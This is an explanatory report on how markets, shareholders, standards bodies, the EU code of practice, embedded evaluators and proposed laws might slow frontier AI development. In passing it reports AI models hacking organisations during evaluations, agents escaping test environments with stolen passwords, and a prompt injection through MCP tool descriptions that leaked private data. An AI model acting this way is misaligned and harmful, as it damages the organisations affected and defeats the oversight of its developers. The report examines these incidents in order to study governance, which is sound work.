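The cost of a six-week delay is small beside swings like these. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion per six weeks. If the delay had cost Anthropic all $7.8 billion, the loss would have been about half a per cent of the company's value, too little to detect in a stock that moved this much. The cost could be larger if a rival took the lead for good.

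Economists try to isolate the effect of news with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market and calculate the abnormal return, the part of the day's change that this pattern doesn't explain:

$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m),$$

where $R$ is the share's return that day, $R_m$ is the market's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the share's usual behaviour. They then compare $AR$ with the size of the share's ordinary unexplained movements. In a standard survey of the method from 1997, MacKinlay gives 120 days as an example of how much history to use. Anthropic had traded for six days before 30 November, so nobody knew what its usual behaviour was.

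Even a perfectly measured abnormal return would not show why investors bought. Some may have hoped that a law would hold back Anthropic's competitors. Others may have thought that caution attracts customers. When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April, the computer scientist Paulo Shakarian told Fortune (2026) that its approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world".

The rise is reasonable evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that any announced delay will lower a lab's share price. It is weak evidence about how investors would react to a delay of a year, or one that lets a competitor take the lead. Many unexpected delays at several listed companies would be better evidence. We also shouldn't expect share prices to properly reflect the risk that AI kills everyone. Thezvi jokes that Anthropic's stock and its bonds would perform identically in that case,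 and no investor could collect on a correct bet that it would happen.

### Votes on AI resolutions

Shareholders who want more caution can propose a resolution at a listed company's annual meeting. Such resolutions are usually advisory, so the board may ignore them even if a majority votes in favour. *Investor Views on AI Oversight* examined 15 votes on AI at American companies up to March 2025, 12 of them at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Average support, adjusted to focus on independent shareholders, was 30%, compared with 16% for environmental and social resolutions generally. The four resolutions with the most support were about misinformation and targeted advertising at Meta and Alphabet.

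Apple shareholders cast 37.5% of their votes in February 2024 for a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported it. At Meta that May, a proposal on misinformation from generative AI got about 17%. Zuckerberg controls around 60% of Meta's votes, so the proposal must have received at least two-fifths of the rest. Neither proposal included a request to delay a model or meet a safety standard before training one.

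The biggest American fund managers mostly voted no. BlackRock supported one of the 15 resolutions, and Vanguard and State Street supported none, while the European managers Allianz GI, Amundi, Candriam and Nordea supported all of them. The American votes are a little odd, because index funds have good reasons to care about safety across the industry. They own shares in most of the large AI companies, so they gain little when one lab overtakes another. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any lab could bring public anger and new regulation on all of them. An index fund also can't sell a company's shares while the company remains in the index, so it can influence the company only through voting and private conversation. Fund managers do have such conversations, but they rarely publish what they asked for.

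Resolutions have since become harder to get onto the ballot. EIN Presswire's *2025 Proxy Season Review* found that fewer environmental and social proposals reached a vote in 2025 because of new guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator.

At Anthropic, the founders' majority also applies to shareholder proposals, as KSL reported. If a safety resolution won 30% of the Class A votes and the founders voted their special share against it, it would get about 15% of the total vote. Under rules the Commission adopted in 2020, a shareholder must hold at least $25,000 of stock for a year, or a smaller amount for longer, before submitting a proposal. If those rules still apply, someone who first bought shares at the offering can't submit a resolution before November 2027.

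## Do standards bodies set the technical norms?

The documents that standards bodies publish have so far had little effect on how labs train frontier models. The norms that labs follow in training came mostly from the labs themselves and from independent testers. Standards bodies can't withhold chips, money or legal permission from a lab, so their documents matter only if labs choose to follow them or if a legislature, a buyer or a court relies on them.

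### Three documents and one training run

Take the run from the cloud example, in which a lab trains a model on 30,000 H100s for 100 days.

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. Its seven main clauses cover context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement (Sajewski, 2024, *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?*). A company can hire an auditor to certify that it meets the requirements. A companion standard for certifiers covers how long audits should take and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate (ISO/IEC, 2025).

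To keep its certificate, our lab would have to name the people responsible for the run, assess the model's risks and its effects on people, keep records and correct problems. But ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't limit the size of the run, list dangerous capabilities or set a test result that would stop training. The auditor mainly checks whether the lab has a suitable procedure and follows it, so a lab could pass with a weak test if it ran the test properly.

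Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The following year, its models hacked three organisations during evaluations. These certificates apply only to a stated set of activities, so Anthropic's may not have covered those evaluations, but a customer who saw it could easily have assumed that it did.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. A lab following it would assign responsibility (Govern), describe what the model is for and whom it could harm (Map), choose ways to measure those harms (Measure), and then decide whether development should go ahead (Manage). The framework advises developers to stop safely if the risk is unacceptable, but it lets them decide what is unacceptable, and nobody checks their decision.

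The engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 7000, a standard on ethics in system design, in 2021 after about five years of work. A lab following the standard would ask people who might be affected by the system what they value, rank the answers and turn them into design requirements. One requirement might be that the model must not help a stalker find someone's home. The lab would mostly meet this requirement after pretraining, when it teaches the model what to refuse. The method suits a product with a known purpose, such as a hospital scheduling tool. A frontier model has no single purpose, so the lab would struggle even to decide whom to ask.

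All three documents would probably improve the record of who decided what, and they might help a careful lab notice a risk it had missed. But they would not lead the lab to shrink or delay the run unless it had already decided what would count as too dangerous.

### From proposal to publication

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) is the main body writing AI standards in Europe. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, set it up in June 2021. Euronews (2025) reported that their members are 34 national standards bodies.

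A standard starts as a proposal from a national body or, if it is meant to support EU law, as a request from the European Commission. A working group of experts writes a draft. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone from a member country can comment without belonging to a standards body. The experts meet to resolve the comments, and a final validation follows. National bodies vote, and larger countries' votes count for more.

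Before that vote, the experts have to reach consensus, which in standards work means general agreement with no sustained opposition from any important group on a substantial issue. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but a determined minority can delay a draft for a long time because the others have to try to resolve its objection.

ISO says its standards usually take about three years to develop. European standards take about six years on average, according to a European Commission figure reported in Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that would cut that average to four years.

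In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act. The Commission announced the first one to gain legal effect, EN 18286 on quality management, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That was 41 months after the request and six weeks after OpenAI released Astra. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 after five months, so a committee that began drafting a test for Fable 5 on its release day would very probably still have been drafting it when the model was replaced.

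Standards bodies tend to write rules about procedure, partly because a requirement to keep records goes out of date much more slowly than a test for hacking ability. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that the focus on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

### Who writes the drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they worked on JTC 21. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company staff worked for American corporations, including four people at Microsoft, four at IBM, two at Amazon and at least one at Google.

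In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission disputed that industry dominates the committee. It cited a survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

Neither figure settles the matter. JTC 21 has more than 300 experts, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), so the campaigners identified fewer than half. If the committee has exactly 300 and the 143 are classified correctly, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere between

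$$\frac{78}{300} = 26\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{78 + 157}{300} \approx 78\%.$$

The two counts may also classify people differently, since a self-employed consultant could be an "independent" in one and a consultant in the other. The Commission holds no official figures. CEN-CENELEC's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them, and participants may not reveal one another's affiliations without consent.

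A head count would be incomplete evidence of influence, because a multinational with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and send an expert through each. One anonymous participant described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have "the same line manager". Companies can also shape a draft before anyone votes. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, explained that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the starting text.

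Other participants provide some counterweight. An association for small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management. Trade unions, consumer groups and environmental groups also have representatives, and the EU pays part of their costs. The Commission has seven officials registered as observers, and in February 2025 it reviewed every draft. It can't write the text, but it can refuse to give a finished standard legal effect.

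Company staff probably have the most influence over detailed wording, because they have the resources to attend every meeting. Which companies attend also matters for frontier AI. Of the four American companies whose counts appear above, only Google owns a frontier lab. IBM's interests in a standard for high-risk systems may be quite different from Anthropic's.

The campaigners complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 about the lack of transparency. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), but her recommendations aren't binding. The Commission had argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that publishing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, since it earns money by selling standards.

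### How a voluntary text gains force

Standards have their strongest legal effect through Article 40 of the AI Act. If the Commission finds that a European standard properly reflects the law, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then counts as harmonised, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply. A company can prove compliance another way, but this is usually more expensive and less certain.

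Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that EN 18286 gives this presumption for Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. The Commission's request to CEN-CENELEC covered only high-risk systems, so EN 18286 would not affect our training run unless the lab also planned to sell a hiring tool.

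A European standard doesn't necessarily meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. SIST's *Information technology* (2026) lists ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard adopted in Slovenia, but the Commission had already ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act. The Commission found that the standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses and that their management systems have different aims. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 still has to show separately that it complies with the Act.

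American states use standards more loosely. California's SB 53 requires large labs to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice, but doesn't make them adopt any particular one. Colorado's AI Act, as signed in 2024, offered a defence to a company that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a similar defence to companies that follow NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI, and neither law punishes a company just for not following these texts.

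Buyers can make a certificate a condition of sale. DQS, a certification company, says that customers increasingly ask AI suppliers to document how they govern AI. DQS has an interest in saying this because it sells such certificates, but the claim is plausible because certificates save buyers from inspecting every supplier themselves.

Courts can use standards as evidence of reasonable care, the level of caution a sensible company would take. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they would have known about from radio forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still held the owner liable, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting a precaution. By the same reasoning, a lab that fully followed ISO/IEC 42001 could still lose if it had skipped an inexpensive and obvious test. A lab that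 skipped a test its competitors all ran would find it even harder to defend itself. No court is known to have judged a frontier training run by any of these standards.

### How late standards delayed a law

CEN-CENELEC planned to finish the AI Act standards by August 2025, a year before the high-risk rules were due to apply. In spring 2025 it moved the date to 2026, Euronews reported. The blogger adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and legal requirements that no existing standard covered.

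In October 2025 the two organisations adopted emergency measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. The measures saved time but gave up some of the review that makes a standard acceptable to people who didn't write it. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned they could undermine consensus.

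Despite these measures, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 to systems in fields such as recruitment and credit, 16 months later than planned, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, a year later. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the reasons given in the law's recitals are late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

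Nobody on JTC 21 had a legal veto over the AI Act, which would have applied even without any standards. But companies could argue that it was unfair to enforce duties before anyone had explained how to meet them, and legislators accepted this. The effect is permanent for some systems, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start will generally be exempt from them unless its maker significantly changes the design. Separate rules apply to systems for public authorities.

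Companies that wanted a delay had a reason to work slowly, but there is no good evidence that they did so deliberately, and adamleonsmith's explanations are probably enough to account for the delay. Legislators also removed the incentive for another delay by setting fixed dates for the duties instead of tying them to the publication of standards. A committee that falls behind again can't postpone the law by itself.

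Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning to use this power but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Its October 2026 proposal would let companies use some intermediate drafts of standards to show compliance. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal.

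The postponement did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025 without a harmonised standard because the EU had a faster substitute.

### The code of practice

That substitute is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the safety chapter wrote that they had worked for nine months. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports nearly 1,000 participants in the whole process. The experts finished much sooner than JTC 21 mainly because they wrote the text themselves and didn't need every participant's consent.

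The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which would include our lab's model. Every lab with such a model must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The lab must write a safety framework, set levels of risk in advance and decide what would make each risk unacceptable. It must also plan lighter tests at chosen points during development, protect the model's weights from theft and send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of its release. If a serious cybersecurity breach involves the model, the lab must file a first report within five days.

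The lab must also divide responsibility for risk among its own people. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and giving assurance that the system works. An executive who wants to release a model should therefore not be the only person judging whether it is safe. The people in these roles also need enough staff, money, information and computing power.

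The code would change our training run more than any other document described so far. The lab would have to test the model during development and not proceed if it found the risk unacceptable. But the lab proposes its own definition of unacceptable risk, and the AI Office can only dispute that definition or use its legal powers.

Campaigners think the labs also had too much influence over the code. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* describes a report in which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claimed that large technology companies had structural advantages from early in the process and pressed the Commission to weaken the text. The companies evidently lobbied, but it is hard to say how much stricter the code would otherwise have been.

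By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, when its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese lab was on the list.

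Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the law. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and should expect more questions. Signing has a smaller legal benefit than following a harmonised standard, because it helps a company demonstrate compliance but doesn't create a presumption of compliance. Many labs signed anyway, which suggests either that they valued the certainty or that the code required little they weren't already doing. The second explanation is at least partly right, since several had published safety frameworks before the experts began drafting the code.

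### Norms that spread by use

The central requirement of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a written framework with capability thresholds, began as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks. The requirement became a commitment in the code in July 2025 and law in California that September. Both texts copied the format of the labs' frameworks. Because Anthropic had shown that such a document was possible, its competitors could not easily tell legislators otherwise.

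| Norm | Who wrote it | Time to take hold |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | JTC 21 | 41 months from the Commission's request to legal effect |
| Published safety frameworks | Anthropic, then other labs | 24 months from the first framework to California's law |
| EU code of practice | Experts whom the Commission appointed | About nine months of drafting |
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | Four months from publication to OpenAI's adoption |

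Labs also develop norms together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes reports on how to run safety tests and write frameworks, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It can work faster than JTC 21 because it needs agreement from only a few companies. But trade unions and consumer groups are not members, and the forum is unlikely to recommend a practice that all its members find inconvenient.

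Independent testers have influence because labs use their methods. In March 2025 METR proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can complete 50% of the time, based on how long the tasks would take a person. OpenAI included METR's assessment of GPT-5 in the safety report it published that August. UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for free in 2024, and METR later moved its own tests to it. Shared software makes tests easier to repeat, and it spreads its designers' choices about how to run and score a model to other organisations. A lab can still decide which results to publish and what to do about a bad one.

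The Model Context Protocol (MCP) spread fastest. Anthropic published it in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, such as a company's calendar or customer records. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support in April. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, which looks after widely used open-source software.

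The protocol owes much of its success to the work it saves. Without a shared protocol, five AI applications that each connect to 1,000 tools need $5 \times 1{,}000 = 5{,}000$ connectors. With one, each application and each tool has to support the protocol only once, which takes $5 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}005$ implementations. Every new user makes the protocol more useful to the others, so even Anthropic's competitors gained by adopting it. By contrast, a lab that runs a costly safety test alone pays the whole cost, and the test doesn't make its competitors' products any more compatible with its own.

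Releasing MCP quickly left security gaps. The first version had no standard way for a remote tool to check who was connecting to it, and Anthropic added one four months later. In April 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs showed that instructions hidden in a malicious tool's description could trick a model into leaking private data. A formal committee might have caught these problems before publication, but developers would probably have adopted something else in the meantime.

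### NIST and AI agents

MCP is mostly useful for AI agents, models that take actions over many steps with little supervision. The US government began work on standards for agents in 2026. In January NIST asked for advice on securing them, and in February its testing center, CAISI, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the goal as agents that people can adopt with confidence, that act securely for their users and that work with one another's systems.

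According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST will support industry-led standards, encourage open-source protocols that developers maintain, and research the security and identity of agents. Identity matters when, for example, an agent asks a bank to make a payment, because the bank needs to know whose agent it is and what the owner has allowed it to do. NIST took comments on a paper about agent identity until 2 April.

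A good identity standard would help a company trace an agent that broke into its systems if the agent used its real credentials. It would help less with agents like those in the summer's incidents, which escaped from test environments and used stolen or guessed passwords. Containing such agents depends mostly on how the lab builds and monitors its tests.

NIST can't make a lab adopt its standards. But the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early, because the standards could later influence government purchasing and how regulators supervise banks. NIST also has to work with choices that developers have already made. MCP was 15 months old when NIST's initiative began, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were already using it.

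## Can anyone slow the whole industry?

A lab can delay its own model, Nvidia can turn away a customer and a ministry can drop a supplier, but the other labs carry on. Even the export order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June left every other lab's models running. TSMC or ASML could slow all the labs at once, but only by also cutting off companies that make phones and computers. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow only itself, and the same is true of countries.

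Economists call this a collective-action problem: each member of a group does better by carrying on, even though they would all do better if everyone held back. Suppose five labs are each considering a pause. Each lab that pauses lowers a shared risk, which is worth 3 to each of the five, but loses progress worth 10 to itself. A lab that pauses alone ends up with $3 - 10 = -7$. If all five pause, each gets $5 \times 3 - 10 = 5$. But a lab that carries on while the other four pause gets $4 \times 3 = 12$. Whatever the others do, each lab is better off by 7 if it carries on.

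These numbers may overstate the loss from pausing, because most of that loss comes from falling behind, and no lab falls behind if they all pause. If each lab lost only 1 in a joint pause, each would get 14. A lab that broke the pause would get 12 plus whatever it gained by pulling ahead. If that gain was less than 2, the pause would hold without any penalty, and labs would mainly need to know that the others had really stopped. If the gain was larger, they would need a way to punish cheating.

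Altman and Amodei emphasise different parts of this problem. OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Better information would help with that. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. He wants a law because information wouldn't stop such a company.

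### What a six-week delay costs

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is about 1.5 months. If "a few months" means three, the delay uses up half of Anthropic's lead over an American rival, and between a quarter and an eighth of its lead over Chinese labs:

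$$\frac{1.5}{3} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{1.5}{6} = \frac{1}{4}, \qquad \frac{1.5}{12} = \frac{1}{8}.$$

If a law delayed every American lab by six weeks, none would fall behind another, and a lab six months ahead of China would keep three-quarters of that lead. So a lab could reasonably support a rule it would be reluctant to follow alone.

The fractions assume that a delayed lab makes no progress, but Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). His median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. If he is roughly right, the delay barely slowed AI. Anthropic could still lose six weeks commercially if its next model reaches customers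 that much later, but it gained six weeks to improve security before the model's weights existed.

### Proposals to slow everyone

In July, frontier lab employees signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, so that no single lab would have to go first. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Labs would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would then govern the pace of development together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

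OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI's parent supported the call, while Trump and Jensen Huang opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. However, companies can voice support without slowing down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) pointed out.

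Amodei's November essay outlined a federal law based on the idea. Labs would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and every lab would have to host embedded evaluators. The government could block releases and internal training, and would hold back models that passed certain capability thresholds until safety caught up. States could set stricter rules, and obeying the law would not protect a lab from lawsuits.

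The most unusual part is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors. Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News. The comparison is apt because the more AI speeds up research, the more the wait slows it proportionally. Suppose a new generation takes 180 days and depends entirely on help from the one before it. A 60-day wait would stretch the cycle to 240 days and cut the pace to three-quarters. If AI had shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would stretch it to 90 days and cut the pace to a third. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could keep helping during the wait.

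Lifland estimates that a legal wait of this length, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He also predicts that Anthropic's 14-day version, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four, which is more than the six-week pretraining delay would. These figures are all midpoints of very wide ranges.

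Altman and Brockman published their own statement on the same day as Amodei. They want to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, with limits that society could loosen as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards, starting with people's ability to monitor what a model is doing, before passing each capability threshold. They want shared standards so that more cautious companies aren't put "at a competitive disadvantage", according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. Unlike Amodei, they didn't explain who would enforce the limits.

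They suggest setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that labs calculate it differently, UA.News reports. This matters partly because models read text in pieces, and labs split it up in different ways. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of $2^{-12}$. If the first reads it as four pieces, its perplexity is $2^{12/4} = 8$. If the second reads it as six, its perplexity is $2^{12/6} = 4$, even though it predicted the sentence no better. Labs could fix this by scoring per character on the same text, but they would have to agree on the text and keep it out of training.

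The AI Futures Project wants to go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. It would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China clearly refused, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China by other means. Lifland's reason is that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead. Amodei, who opposes a pause, seems to think that careful development can make the risks very small much sooner. If safety research needs about a year, the United States could perhaps provide most of that time alone, but no American law could provide ten years.

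Some members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In July, Representative Ted Lieu put forward a bill that would make labs report incidents to the government and prepare responses ranging from slowing down to a complete shutdown, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

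### Fears about who writes and enforces the rules

Critics suspect that the leading labs want rules that would keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) answered in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere. Sincere people can also write rules that suit them, so this only partly answers the charge. A year later someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted for congressional offices. The draft would have overridden some state laws, and the company promised to revise it after an outcry.

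The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument over AI is loud and the public is wary of the industry. A legally required wait would also hurt the leaders by helping followers catch up, since the lab with the best model gains most from using it for research. Mandatory tests and audits, however, would favor large labs, which can afford them more easily than a newcomer approaching the frontier.

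Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, raises another objection, arguing that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. His worry is reasonable, since officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes and little written evidence when they issued the export order in June. Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still rather the government decided than the companies.

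### Building, checking and stopping

Rosenbacke and colleagues separate the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. Labs build and decide, while outside evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank examiners have three things the evaluators lack: pay that doesn't come from the bank, a known series of escalating steps, and the power to act at the end of those steps, for instance by freezing a product.

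The labs' arrangements mostly support them. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of access, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms that Apollo Research accepted at OpenAI.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish | Announced power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's pace | Internal test scores, compute figures, about 15 interviews | Whatever Anthropic did not redact | None |
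| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, minus narrow categories set in advance | None |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Findings that Anthropic approves | None |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | Two reports, minus confidential details | None |

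The criticism is only partly right about pay. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although labs give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But the labs choose who evaluates them.

Some evaluators can't issue warnings freely. SecureBio needs approval to publish. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. METR, Transluce and Goodfire signed agreements with OpenAI at the same time. Mowshowitz thinks the four arrangements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

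METR's work on Anthropic shows what warnings achieve. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its own conclusion. Among other problems, the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it. METR later said that the public version of Anthropic's August report also understated how fast research was accelerating.

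METR estimated in its November report that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the change. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had no power to make Anthropic respond.

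Amodei announced the six-week pretraining delay on 30 November, 25 days after METR published its report. The report may have added to the pressure on Anthropic, but it can't have prompted the original decision, because the company's 26 October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. METR may still have influenced that decision privately, since its staff had been working with Anthropic staff since August.

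Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that revealing exactly what had sped up the research could show other labs how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep some details from the public, but not from an official who could act on them. He also said the review was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, which has better terms. Anthropic could redact anything in the review, but under the embedded agreement METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the contents.

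A warning can also lead someone with more power to act. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court could eventually order OpenAI to change its practices, but probably long after the models in question are out of date.

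Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract that would let an outside supervisor halt very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and agents that work outside a test environment. This right would take effect only once a set number of labs had signed, as with some treaties, so no lab would have to go first. The researchers admit that a lab facing an expensive stop could withdraw. Anthropic's draft bill would be harder to escape. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards, with an independent evaluator's assessment supporting the request.

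### Competition law

The labs can't agree among themselves to slow down without legal risk. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to deals that restrict output. A joint promise to postpone new models could look very much like such a deal.

A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding because it feared that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and said that anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in some industry should take the matter to Congress. A court would probably give the same answer to a lab that defended a joint pause on safety grounds. Courts are more tolerant of shared technical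 standards, so an agreement to run the same safety test carries less legal risk than an agreement on when to train.

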